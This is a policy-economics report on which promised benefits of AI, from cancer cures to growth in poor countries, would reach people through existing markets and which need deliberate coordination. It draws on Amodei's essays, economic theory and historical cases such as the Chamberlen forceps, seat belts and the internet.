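# Which promised benefits of AI arrive by default and which require deliberate coordination

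## The promises and the economics needed to judge them

The promised benefits of artificial intelligence are the large improvements in health, income, climate and public life that AI companies expect their systems to bring about. Companies, economists and governments disagree about how much of this will arrive by default. A benefit arrives by default if it would reach people through existing markets, laws and public programmes without a new joint effort. For example, a firm buys a coding assistant because it saves money. Other benefits need deliberate coordination, meaning a new joint effort by governments, firms or donors to supply something that their separate incentives would not. The standard example is a vaccine against a disease whose patients have almost no money. The distinction matters because a government that spends money and attention on benefits that would arrive anyway has less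 of both for benefits that need coordination.

### The list of promises

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the fullest list of promised benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024). It covers five areas: physical health, mental health, economic development and poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. Amodei forecasts what would follow in the 5 to 10 years after the arrival of "powerful AI", which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

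Amodei's central guess is that AI could speed up the most important discoveries in biology to at least ten times the present rate, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He makes most of his health forecasts by asking what biologists would have achieved by 2100 and moving it to an earlier date.

| Promise | Forecast for the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | Amodei's reservation |
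|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Worldwide eradication depends on poverty and inequality |
| Cancer | Cuts of 95% or more in deaths and new cases | Some rare, difficult cancers may persist |
| Genetic disease | Prevention of most cases through embryo screening, and perhaps cures for most living patients | Diseases that affect a large share of the body's cells may hold out |
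| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Mental illness | Cures or very effective treatment for most conditions | Conditions rooted in brain structure may be harder |
| Lifespan | A doubling, to about 150 years | Hard to confirm within the period |
| Health in poor countries | Perhaps half of AI's health benefits reach even the poorest | Needs a huge effort from donors, campaigners and policymakers |
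| Income in poor countries | Very fast growth that closes much of the gap with rich countries | A hope more than a forecast |
| Food | A second Green Revolution, after the 20th century's jump in crop yields | A possibility only |
| Climate | Technology that makes mitigation far cheaper and less disruptive | Technology is not the only obstacle |
| Peace and democracy | No built-in tendency towards either | Depends on political struggle |
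| Work | People stay useful for a while; later the economy may need a new design | No clear answer |

Some of these figures have weaker support than they appear to. Amodei supports the cancer forecast by noting that death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that pace, the rate would fall by about 87% in a century, and a 95% cut would take nearly 150 years. His forecast therefore requires new kinds of treatment, which he does expect, as well as a faster version of the existing trend. The lifespan forecast extends the near-doubling of life expectancy in the 20th century, but he concedes that most of that gain came from preventing early deaths, many of them in childhood, rather than from slowing aging.

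### How Amodei ranks them

Amodei's list of benefits is already sorted by confidence. Early in the essay, he explains that Anthropic talks more about risks than benefits because people can still do a great deal about the risks, whereas market forces drive the development of AI and "many (not all)" of its benefits. Both seem inevitable to him unless the risks derail everything. This is close to saying that many benefits arrive by default, but he does not maintain that view through the whole list.

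He is most confident about medical discovery, because he thinks extra intelligence helps a lot there and because medicines have an unusually good record of reaching patients once developed. He contrasts this with nuclear power, which works but has been held back by regulation and public fear. He is less confident about reducing poverty, because many people in an economy would have to change what they do, and because corruption and weak institutions get in the way. Mobile phones reached sub-Saharan Africa through ordinary sales, without philanthropy, and he thinks some AI-driven technology may spread the same way. But he calls the growth rates he hopes for "a dream scenario, not what happens by default".

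He sees "no strong reason" to expect AI to help peace and democracy by its nature. It would be useful to both sides in any conflict and would probably improve propaganda and surveillance. He calls work the most difficult question of all, mainly because societies settle such questions slowly and in ways that nobody plans.

The ranking probably deserves more weight than the numbers. The numbers are guesses by the head of a company that sells AI, who describes himself as an informed amateur in development economics. But he had a commercial reason to promise more on poverty and democracy, and didn't. His confidence also falls consistently as results depend less on discovery and more on people agreeing to act.

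### What AI leaders have said since

Amodei discussed who benefits at greater length in his later statements. In May 2025 he described a future in which medicine has cured cancer and the economy grows by 10% a year, while 20% of people have no job (CNN, 2025). In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called his earlier vision a dream of a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks. Later that year, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that the main economic problem would be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits" rather than growth. By then he was asking for coordination even on health, the promise he had been surest of. He feared that new drug candidates would overwhelm regulators, whose process typically takes 7 to 8 years. One of his remedies was for allied democracies to harmonise their approval rules, as part of a wider effort to bring the benefits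 to developing countries.

On 15 August 2026, Amodei went further in a post on X, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). He wrote that saying AI will cure cancer had become a cliché, and that most people think it deceptive: "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer." He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". According to *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026), he pledged to make no empty promises until there were real accomplishments to show.

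Large claims soon returned. In September, Mion (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* that Amodei predicted AI could help cure most diseases within 5 to 10 years. On 10 November, Anthropic began marketing its shares to investors with a video in which Amodei said cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, as quoted in *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026). Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, replied that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years is impossible. Anthropic's founders were more careful in their letter to investors, writing of AI "potentially" curing these diseases.

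The dates in the video are consistent with the 2024 essay. *Policy on the AI Exponential* put powerful AI a year or two away if current trends held, so the essay's original window of 5 to 10 years would run from roughly 2032 to 2038, and the late 2036 deadline promised to investors falls within it. However, the sentence in the video omits the essay's exceptions for stubborn cancers and for brain damage that nobody can reverse.

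Other executives have made similar promises with less detail. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in September 2025 that "Maybe with 10GW of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer". Transformer, a publication about AI, pointed out that by August 2026 AI data centres worldwide had an estimated 30 gigawatts, though spread over many companies and tasks, and no drug labelled as an AI discovery had reached the market. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta asked the US government that month to streamline the testing and approval of new treatments. Elon Musk responded "AI will do it" to Amodei's remark about actually curing cancer, according to Webull's *Elon Musk Says ‘AI Will Do It’*. Altman has also criticised people who promise too much, in a podcast interview that The New World interpreted as criticism of Amodei.

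Several replies to the August post doubted that cures would be enough to earn public trust. Constantin (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, cites an OpenAI employee who pointed out that drug companies constantly produce advances and remain among the least trusted businesses. She wrote that people would also judge AI companies on prices, access, lobbying and who ends up with the power. Ma reports that Amodei concedes the concern about power, accepting that AI tends to concentrate it because models improve with the resources spent on them and few organisations can spend enough.

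### Five ideas from economics

Many economists class AI with the steam engine and electricity as a general-purpose technology. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the term its usual definition in 1995: a technology that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. Electricity fits this definition because it was used in homes, factories and railways. Generators and motors also kept getting better, and other firms built refrigerators and washing machines around them.

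Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also found a weakness in how markets develop such technologies. A better motor makes a washing machine more worth designing, and a popular washing machine makes the motor more worth improving. But the motor maker and the washing machine maker don't collect the gains they create for each other, so both invest less, and later, than they would if they planned together. Markets may therefore be slow to deliver even the benefits that they eventually provide.

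A complementary input is something else that must be present for a technology to be useful, as running water is for a washing machine. Amodei gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes and so gains little from hiring more pilots. If every flight takes one plane and one pilot, the number of flights equals the number of planes or the number of pilots, whichever is smaller. With ten planes and ten pilots, an eleventh pilot adds no flights. Planes have become the bottleneck, the scarce input that limits output however cheap the other inputs become.

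If AI makes intelligence abundant, progress will be limited by the other things it depends on. Amodei lists the speed of the physical world (cells divide at their own pace), missing data, problems too chaotic to predict, laws and human habits, and the laws of physics. *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) highlights his line "Intelligence may be very powerful, but it isn't magic fairy dust". Fidji Simo, a co-founder of ChronicleBio, thinks AI could eventually cure all diseases but warns that smarter models will not be enough, according to Benzinga's *ChronicleBio Cofounder Fidji Simo Says AI Could Transform Disease Treatment*. So there is wide agreement that bottlenecks exist, but not on how long they will last. Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of them in time, for instance by designing experiments that need no live animals. Transformer doubts that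 this can happen fast in medicine, because the data that would let AI skip slow experiments must come from slow experiments.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. A household that heats with wood saves money while its neighbours breathe the smoke, and the price of the wood doesn't include that harm. Benefits can spill over too, as when one person's flu vaccination protects the rest of the office. Buyers and sellers have little reason to count either effect, so markets tend to produce too much smoke and too few vaccinations. Cheaper technology only partly solves this, because many households will keep their stoves if a clean heater still costs more than wood, even when the smoke harms their neighbours.

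Street lighting is a public good, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others and that it is hard to exclude anyone. A street lamp benefits residents whether or not they paid for it. Each resident does best by letting the others pay, but if they all do that, the street stays dark. Eradicating a disease has the same structure on a world scale, because people benefit whether or not they helped pay for it. It took an organised campaign to eradicate smallpox in the 1970s.

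Willingness to pay is the most that a buyer would give for something, and it depends on income as well as need. Two people with the same toothache may offer a dentist $300 and $10, and a dentist who wants to earn the most will treat the first. Amodei puts income per head at about $75,000 in the United States and $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, a gap of more than 37 to 1, and companies choosing which diseases to work on face buyers whose incomes differ that much. Falling prices can partly make up for this gap, as they did when mobile phones went from a luxury to something cheap enough for most people to own. This is harder for a medicine that only poor patients need, because there are no rich early buyers to cover the cost of inventing it.

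People who accept all five ideas still disagree about which matters most for AI. Some expect markets to spread the gains, because competition will push prices down until almost everyone can buy. Others think institutions determine how quickly the gains arrive. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for example, regard AI as a normal technology that organisations will take decades to absorb. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson are the best-known defenders of the view that who gains depends on power, because whoever controls a technology chooses what it is used for. A fourth group would pay for what markets don't provide, using public money or philanthropy. Fortune (2026) reports, for example, that Anthropic's co-founders have all promised 80% of their wealth to philanthropy.

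## What it means for a benefit to arrive by default

When Amodei wrote that very fast growth in poor countries would not happen by default, he was comparing a future in which people make a special effort to help those countries grow with one in which they carry on much as they do now. Any claim about what happens by default needs a description of that second future, the baseline, but public arguments about AI often leave it vague. The baseline here is what existing markets, laws and public programmes would do without a new joint effort. A new law or tax counts as a joint effort even if only one government passes it, because it commits many people at once.

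A benefit expected by default may still fail to arrive. The baseline forecast assumes that companies keep competing and courts keep enforcing contracts, and a war or financial crisis could upset either assumption. Default benefits can also cost money. An office that pays full price for a coding assistant gets a default benefit, whereas people may ignore something free. Governments can be heavily involved too. When Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, pays for a new cancer drug under its existing rules, the drug arrives by default.

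Coordination can consist of lifting a restriction. The US government once deliberately degraded civilian GPS signals for national-security reasons, until the Clinton administration ended the practice. In *Governments Must Shape AI's Future*, Mazzucato and Gernone (2024) credit that decision with a wave of new navigation and logistics services, which private firms then built for their own reasons.

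### O'Keefe's distinction

Cullen O'Keefe, who then worked at OpenAI, made a similar distinction in a series of blog posts. In *Introducing "AI Benefits"* (2020), he expected markets to create and distribute many of the good things that AI makes possible. But he wanted to know what good he could do compared with doing nothing, so he used the term "AI Benefits" only for benefits that profit-seeking businesses would not find and sell on their own.

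He said businesses leave out some benefits because of externalities, willingness to pay, and bounded rationality. His example of an externality was AI that helps to slow climate change, and he noted that the creators of the internet probably captured very little of the good it did. Bounded rationality means that people have limited attention and reasoning, so they may undervalue a product that would help them.

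O'Keefe's definition leaves open how much markets fail to supply. They could provide most of AI's value and still leave out things that matter enormously to the people who need them. The definition also depends on motive, since he counted a company's gift as a non-market benefit if the company gave it to do good. Motives are hard to observe, and a company that gives away software may also want customers. Comparing with a baseline avoids the need to judge motives.

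This report differs from O'Keefe in two other ways because he was writing for individual benefactors. They can't do much about market incentives, so he mostly took those incentives as fixed. Changing them is one of a government's main options, and this report counts a new carbon price as coordination. O'Keefe also compared benefits with what markets would do, whereas the baseline here includes public programmes. If a health ministry already vaccinates every child and would routinely add a new vaccine to its schedule, that vaccine arrives by default.

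According to *Preparing for Launch*, by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that works on innovation policy, many of AI's benefits "may not come quickly (or at all) by default". Its examples include treatments that nobody can patent and AI that repeats published experiments to check them. Both fit O'Keefe's account, because the seller can't collect enough of the value. But IFP also blames slow drug approval, objections to clean energy projects, and scientific data that government computer systems make inaccessible. These obstacles can hold up a benefit even when there is a willing seller and a willing buyer.

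### Whether, when, to whom and how much

IFP's phrase "quickly (or at all)" covers whether a benefit comes and when, but a full answer also covers who gets it and how much of it they get. Suppose a new treatment could save 100,000 lives a year if every patient received it. By default it would reach half of them, starting in 2040, while a joint effort would bring it to all of them from 2034. The effort would save 100,000 lives a year for the first six years, or 600,000 in total, and 50,000 a year from 2040, because half of the patients would by then have had the treatment anyway. Crediting the effort with 100,000 lives a year forever would exaggerate its effect, but dismissing it because the treatment was coming anyway would ignore most of what it achieved.

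Speeding up a benefit can be very valuable even if it would have arrived anyway. Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up Covid vaccines, helped produce one in nine months, more than ten times the normal speed by IFP's estimate. Drug companies would probably have made Covid vaccines without the programme because rich countries were desperate to buy them, so its main achievement was getting them sooner.

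Other disputes are about who benefits. *Acceleration is not a strategy* (2026), a report by the British think tank IPPR, calls on governments to steer AI towards public value, and in a statement on the report IPPR warned of "benefits that never reach most people". Someone could accept that warning and still expect the technology to arrive fast. How much people benefit is also separate from whether they have the technology. A school that buys an AI tutor but uses it once a month gets little of the benefit.

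### The six conditions

The case for default arrival rests on six conditions. If all six hold for a promised benefit, it should reach most people without a new joint effort. The list is our own, based on the economics in the previous section and the reasons that O'Keefe and IFP give.

| Condition | Premise | How it can fail | Coordination that answers the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Someone puts AI to work on the problem | Firms and researchers prefer more profitable or fashionable problems | Grants, prizes or public research programmes for the neglected problem |
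| Complements | The other necessary inputs exist or will follow | A drug waits for trial patients, or a solar farm for a power line | Joint investment in the missing input, or a change to the rule that holds it up |
| Payment | Suppliers can collect enough from those who benefit | Patients are poor, or people can enjoy the result without paying | Subsidies, a carbon price, or pull funding (money promised in advance to whoever delivers a specified result) |
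| Adoption | Those who decide on use gain by it | A hospital pays for a tool that saves money only for insurers | Laws, payment rules or training that change what the decision-maker gains or loses |
| Reach | The benefit spreads to poor and remote people | Serving the next village costs more than it earns | Public delivery, or subsidies for connections and local-language versions |
| Share | The gains spread beyond a few owners | One supplier keeps prices high, or workers lose more in wages than they gain from cheaper goods | Competition law, open licences, taxes and transfers |

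A failed condition doesn't always stop a benefit. Weak complements often just delay it, and when reach is poor, people in cities may still get everything that was promised. The conditions also affect one another. Where suppliers can earn money, someone will usually aim at the problem, so solving payment often solves much of the aim problem too, though perhaps not all of it. Partnership on AI (2021), a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and civil-society groups, argues that the direction of AI depends on what innovators choose to pursue in their own interests, within limits set by markets, laws and the norms of their field. Researchers may neglect a profitable problem because it is dull, or because nobody has collected the data.

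It is easy to choose the wrong remedy. A research grant does little for a tool that already works but loses money for the hospitals that use it. The remedy also need not involve AI. O'Keefe's *Direct and Indirect Approaches to AI Benefits* points out that an algorithmic trading company would probably do more good by giving away some of its profits than by applying its software to social problems. In his opposite example, a start-up that builds translation tools for a language spoken mainly by poor people could hardly make a profit, but could do a lot of good by subsidising its service.

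### The obstetric forceps

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could grip a baby's head and deliver the child alive from an obstructed birth. Earlier instruments mostly served to remove babies that had already died. The family kept the design secret for over a century. According to *Childbirth's hidden revolution* (Banoub, Hill and Bonello, 2025), the Chamberlens arrived with a large carved box, shut the relatives out of the room and blindfolded the mother, while assistants sang and rang bells to hide what was happening.

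Most of the six conditions held. The Chamberlens worked on an important problem, the forceps needed little besides a trained user, patients paid well, and any surgeon who had the forceps stood to gain by using them. The sharing condition failed because the family expected to earn more by keeping the forceps secret than by letting rivals copy them. The reach condition then failed too, because one family could attend only a limited number of births.

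The family did try to sell its secret, and in 1670 Hugh Chamberlen offered it to the French government. François Mauriceau, the most famous obstetrician in France, tested him on a woman with a severely deformed pelvis, and she and the baby died. Chamberlen later found buyers in the Dutch Republic. The historian Adrian Wilson writes that a group of surgeons bought the family's instruments there around 1694, and that they and their successors kept selling them in secret until about 1750.

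Parliament might have bought the secret and published it. Gooch, in *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery*, describes a petition to the House of Commons, found in the family's old house, which hints that Chamberlen would reveal his method for money. One difficulty with such a deal, as the failure in Paris shows, is that a buyer can't inspect a secret before paying and has to judge it by a few results, which may be unlucky or badly chosen.

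The forceps eventually arrived by default, without any joint effort, but roughly a hundred years late for almost everyone. The Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn publicly demonstrated a similar device in 1723. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) says he invented it independently, and uses the story to introduce a moral argument that everyone has a claim to benefit from advanced technology. It also says that forceps became part of standard practice within a decade, which is probably too fast. The Science Museum Group's *Chamberlen-type obstetrical forceps* agrees that surgeons generally knew of the instrument by the 1730s but adds that it took time to come into extensive use, and the Dutch surgeons still had a secret worth selling in the 1740s.

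### The three-point seat belt

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh contrast the forceps with the three-point seat belt, which crosses the chest and hips. Nils Bohlin designed it for Volvo, which introduced it in 1959 and let other manufacturers use the patent for free. Volvo says it opened the patent immediately, while Lemelson-MIT's short biography, *Nils Bohlin*, dates the decision to around 1963.

Volvo's gift doesn't fit neatly into either category. No government or group of firms organised it, so it wasn't coordination in the sense used here. But someone looking only at Volvo's incentives in 1958 would probably have expected the company to charge royalties. The baseline can include the kinds of giving that firms already do regularly, but it can't rely on one particular act of generosity.

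The free patent solved the problem of share, but adoption was harder. Drivers found belts awkward, and Volvo admits that its customers resisted at first. According to NHTSA, the US road safety agency, new American cars had integrated lap and shoulder belts only from 1974. The National Academies' *Overview of NHTSA Passenger Car Campaign* reports that only about 11% of American drivers wore a belt in 1979. Persuasion had small effects. An advertising campaign that spent nearly $1 million in south-east Michigan raised use by 4 or 5 percentage points, and national use rose from about 11% to 14% during an education drive between 1981 and 1984.

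Ignorance only partly explained why many Americans didn't wear seat belts. The Marist Poll cites a 1985 study for carmakers in which 86% of Americans believed that belts saved lives but only 41% used them. The real gap was probably wider, since observers had found 14% of drivers wearing belts the year before.

Laws made a much bigger difference. From 1984 to 1987, 31 US states began requiring seat belt use, and national use tripled to 42%. The states that passed laws gained more than 30 percentage points on average, although some of the gain often faded within a year. Australian laws had already raised use from just over 20% to about 75%. NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) puts use among American adults in front seats at 91.3%. The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015) cites the agency's estimate that seat belts saved 329,715 lives in the United States between 1960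 and 2012. Belts help only the people who wear them, so a large part of that total probably depended on the laws.

Carmakers funded the main group lobbying for state seat belt laws after 1984, because under federal policy they would not have to install automatic restraints, such as air bags, if belt laws covered two-thirds of the population. This incentive led the firms to do much of the political work. An earlier attempt at coordination had gone badly. Some 1974 cars had interlocks, which stopped the engine from starting until the driver buckled up. Belt use in some of those models rose to 60% or more, but drivers objected so strongly that Congress repealed the interlock requirement the same year.

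### The internet

The internet began through coordination, and markets took over later. A US defence research agency paid for ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, to connect research institutions. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research for the US government, later ran a backbone network that linked universities and supercomputers. According to the Internet Society's *Happy Birthday, Backbone*, NSF's rules limited commercial traffic on the backbone, and in 1991 the few commercial networks set up their own exchange.

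Handing the internet to business was itself a policy. Greenstein (2000), in *Computers and the Internet*, describes NSF's years of work to move it from government-funded laboratories and universities into commercial hands. Once NSF removed its restrictions, tens of thousands of firms entered. Greenstein (2001), in *Commercialization of the Internet*, gives several reasons why this went so well. Few of the feared technical problems appeared, and entrepreneurs soon learned that they could make money by selling access and adapted the service to new places and uses. Greenstein gives some of the credit to luck, because the World Wide Web took off at the same time and suited decentralised decisions. A 1989 federal plan, quoted in a Belfer Center paper also titled *Commercialization of the Internet*, shows that officials had intended industry to take over, but they could hardly have planned for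 the Web.

Whether the internet arrived by default therefore depends on the year used as the baseline. In 1969 no existing market was going to build it. By the late 1990s companies were connecting homes and offices because it was profitable, and a large new public programme to connect rich cities would probably have added little. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite an estimate that two billion people still have no internet access.

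A promised benefit of AI could change category in the same way. IFP gives the example of the Human Genome Project, a public effort that put human gene sequences in the public domain and helped prevent broad patents on them. After such an effort, companies may develop many of the products by themselves, and further public money has to be justified by what they still leave undone.

### Do markets ever act alone?

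Critics can also use the internet's history to reject the whole distinction. If every market rests on institutions that people built on purpose, perhaps nothing arrives by default. In *How Internet Became Commercial*, a review of a later book by Greenstein, Altschuler (2016) stresses that the market did not coordinate every innovative decision. He credits government policies, including antitrust prosecutions, with encouraging dispersed decisions and giving many different innovators room to act. Weyl, Evans and White argue in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* that industrialisation, electricity and the internet each needed decades of deliberate investment in laws, skills and organisations to succeed.

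A benefit can arrive by default even if it depends on institutions that took deliberate coordination to build, because those institutions are now part of the baseline. A government deciding next year's budget already has courts, patents and technical standards. It is deciding whether to add something, so the useful comparison is with what would happen if it added nothing. American drivers who wear seat belts today do so under laws that campaigners fought for in the 1980s, and nobody needs to repeat that campaign for the next new car to protect its driver. Saying that a benefit "arrives by default" is therefore neither praise for markets nor an argument for cutting the institutions behind them.

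The reply still leaves some cases unclear. A drug regulator that hires a few more reviewers from its normal budget is behaving as it always has, while a legislature that creates a new approval route for AI-designed drugs is making a new effort. People can reasonably disagree about the many cases in between.

A harder problem is that the baseline may get worse if nobody acts. Weyl and colleagues think that AI is advancing far faster than the institutions meant to absorb it. Amodei's worry about drug regulators is one example. If a regulator receives three times as many applications and can review no more than before, the queue grows every year, and a forecast based on today's approval times will be too optimistic. The baseline has to describe how existing institutions would cope with the extra work AI brings them, and their current performance alone doesn't show that.

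## Which problems AI is put to work on

The first of the six conditions, aim, is easy to meet when applying AI to a problem is profitable. It is harder when a problem is very important but solving it earns little, or when the owners of the best models limit who may use them and for what.

### How profit steers invention

Directed technical change is the economic theory of what inventors choose to work on, and Daron Acemoglu did much to develop it. An inventor compares the cost of developing a product with what it would earn, which depends on how many people would buy it, what each would pay, and how much the inventor could keep before rivals copied the idea. Research therefore moves towards large markets where patents, secrecy or a head start protect the returns. Each success leaves trained people, data and tools that make the next project in the same field cheaper, so a field's early lead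 can grow.

Suppose two AI tools each cost $20 million to develop and each create $100 million of benefit a year. The first saves office workers time, and their employers would pay $50 million a year for it. The second helps rural nurses recognise dangerous infections, but their clinics can afford only $2 million a year. The first would earn back its cost in under five months and the second in ten years, so a firm builds the first.

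Drug development provides some evidence that inventors work more on products with larger markets. As the ages of Americans changed, the market grew for some types of drug and shrank for others. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn found that when the potential market for a type of drug grew by 1%, the number of new non-generic drugs of that type rose by about 4%.

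### Automation or help for workers

Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo applied similar reasoning to AI in a 2019 commentary for Project Syndicate. They distinguish automation, which replaces people in a task, from technology that gives people new tasks or makes them better at their work. AI could do either. Used in the second way, it could show teachers what each pupil needs or help nurses offer more personalised treatment.

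They expect firms to neglect these uses, partly because automation already has an early lead. A handful of large technology companies also pay for most AI research, and their business models depend on automation. Tax systems favour automation too, by taxing labour while subsidising equipment. For example, if a worker earns $50,000 and employment taxes add $10,000, a firm saves money by replacing the worker with a machine that costs $55,000 a year. Without the tax, the worker would be cheaper. Firms may therefore automate even when the machine is not very productive.

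Recent evidence on this argument is mixed. The June Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026), a regular study of how people use Claude, compared conversations about the work of high-paid and low-paid occupations. In the best-paid third, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as in the worst-paid third, but users took 1.53 times as many turns. People were still closely involved in the best-paid work, so Claude looks to have been helping them more than replacing them.

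When people wrote a blog post or article in Claude's ordinary chat or its office product, Cowork, the median conversation had 13 rounds. The median session for the same kind of writing in Claude Code, which Anthropic built for programming, had a single human prompt. Users still delegated more in Claude Code when Anthropic compared sessions that ran on the same model, which suggests that the product around a model affects how much work people hand over. This supports Acemoglu and Restrepo's view that the direction of AI is a choice, though it doesn't show that firms are choosing badly.

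### One model, many uses

The theory fits AI less well than it fits drugs, because a drug for one disease rarely treats another, whereas a general model can serve thousands of purposes. Its profitable uses can, in effect, cover most of the cost of the unprofitable ones. If a company has already trained a model to sell to offices, adapting it for rural nurses might cost $1 million instead of $20 million, and the clinics' $2 million a year would then be enough.

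Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes a project in which a general-purpose model rewrote more than 30 open-source programs that predict and design biological molecules. The work took just under four weeks and made the programs about four times faster on average. Anthropic gave away the improved code. In earlier experiments, Anthropic had let Claude spend up to $10,000 on computing for each target molecule, more than the vast majority of protein designers could afford.

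But other scientists had already built those 30 programs for biology, and Anthropic decided to spend time improving them. A general model makes specialised work cheaper but does not ensure that anyone does it. The nurses' tool would also need records of local infections and tests on real patients, which office software does not provide. The objection to Acemoglu and Restrepo is therefore strongest where the model is nearly the whole product, as in tutoring or translation.

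### What people use AI for

Tutoring is probably the best example of a use that spread without anyone directing AI towards it. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts tutoring at roughly 10% of all messages, which would be about 250 million a day. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring, made up around 29%. According to Gizmodo, the non-work share of ChatGPT use rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later, and only 4.2% of messages were about programming.

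By August 2026 ChatGPT had more than 1 billion users. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found that practical guidance, writing and looking up information were still the leading uses, while making and analysing images and other media was growing fastest. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes company accounts and the coding agent Codex, so these figures miss a lot of paid work and probably understate business and technical uses.

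In Anthropic's June figures, explanations made up 17% of Claude chat and Cowork conversations, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth, not counting Claude Code. Use is becoming more varied. The Decoder reports that the ten most common tasks on Claude's website and apps fell from 24% of traffic to 19% in the three months to February 2026.

AI conversations about better-paid work tend to use more computing. Anthropic measured this in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and found that a typical work conversation in the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many as one in the worst-paid third. There were large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used only a twentieth as many tokens.

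Companies first used AI for general office work. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* lists finding information, drafting documents, analysing data and writing code among the early uses. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that health-related documentation was among the fastest-growing work tasks on individual ChatGPT accounts during that period. This may save doctors and nurses time, but that is a much smaller benefit than curing diseases.

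Message counts are a poor guide to which uses of AI are neglected, because a project that leads to a vaccine might take fewer messages than one town's requests for dinner recipes. They are a better guide to what companies have reason to improve. Axios points out that growing personal use could help OpenAI's advertising business. Advertising lets a company earn money from people who would never subscribe, which gives it a reason to serve them, but also a reason to build products that hold people's attention.

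Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* lists healthcare among the areas that attracted the most private AI investment in 2024, although AI infrastructure received far more. Much of that infrastructure can also serve medicine, so healthcare's share probably understates how much health will gain from AI investment.

### Paying for science and health

Philanthropy can direct AI towards problems that customers don't pay to solve. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit legally separate from its business, expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. The money would go to life sciences, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", which means preparing society for the problems AI may cause. That sum included early spending towards an existing $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience. The first $100 million of life-science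 grants followed in April, according to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*.

At $1 billion a year, the OpenAI Foundation would need 25 years to meet its $25 billion commitment, even if every dollar counted towards it. It plans to grow quickly, but it needs people to choose and manage grants. In a later recruitment notice, it called its team "still small" and advertised more than 20 roles, including a head of grant operations.

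The Foundation has made Alzheimer's disease a priority. Drug companies already have a strong reason to work on it, because many patients live in rich countries and a good treatment would be very profitable. Grants could still pay for shared data or for studies of drugs that nobody can patent, but they would probably change the direction of research more if they went to diseases whose patients are poor.

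Anthropic gives scientists free use of its models. Its *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) describes partnerships with 20 organisations and research groups, in a programme that began in May 2025. In August 2026 Anthropic also offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted one-year subscriptions, and up to $50,000 in credits for each accepted project. Scientists propose the projects, so the company doesn't have to guess which problems matter. The credits don't pay for laboratory staff or clinical trials.

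Governments also direct AI towards science. The US government started the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to build an AI research platform using federal scientific data and supercomputers. A programme like this can help with problems that have no obvious customer, but officials have to choose well among them.

### AlphaFold

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the best-known case of a company giving away a scientific result from AI. It predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2021 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute, a publicly funded research centre, opened a database of predictions that anyone, including drug companies, can use for free. A year later it held more than 200 million predictions.

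Public effort had made protein structure prediction unusually easy for an AI company to take on. Scientists had been depositing protein structures in a free archive, the Protein Data Bank, since the 1970s. A regular contest called CASP had compared prediction methods since 1994. DeepMind therefore had both training data and a clear measure of success. Many important problems have neither, and a company may avoid them even if a solution would be valuable.

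DeepMind gained prestige by giving away AlphaFold's predictions, and it would have struggled to charge for most of them anyway. It put more restrictions on AlphaFold 3, which can also predict how proteins interact with possible drugs. In 2024 DeepMind first offered AlphaFold 3 only through a website with usage limits, and later released the code for non-commercial use. Isomorphic Labs, which has the same parent company, uses this kind of technology to design drugs. Someone forecasting from commercial incentives would probably not have predicted AlphaFold's free database or Volvo's free patent, but the more restricted release of AlphaFold 3 is closer to what they would have expected.

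### Prices and downloadable models

By setting its price, a model's developer decides who can afford to try it on a new problem. Free accounts let people experiment with uses that no company planned, but the strongest models can be expensive. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices from $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so a job that reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 costs $12. An American marketing manager on $80 an hour earns that in nine minutes, while someone on the average income that Amodei gives for sub-Saharan Africa needs more than two days.

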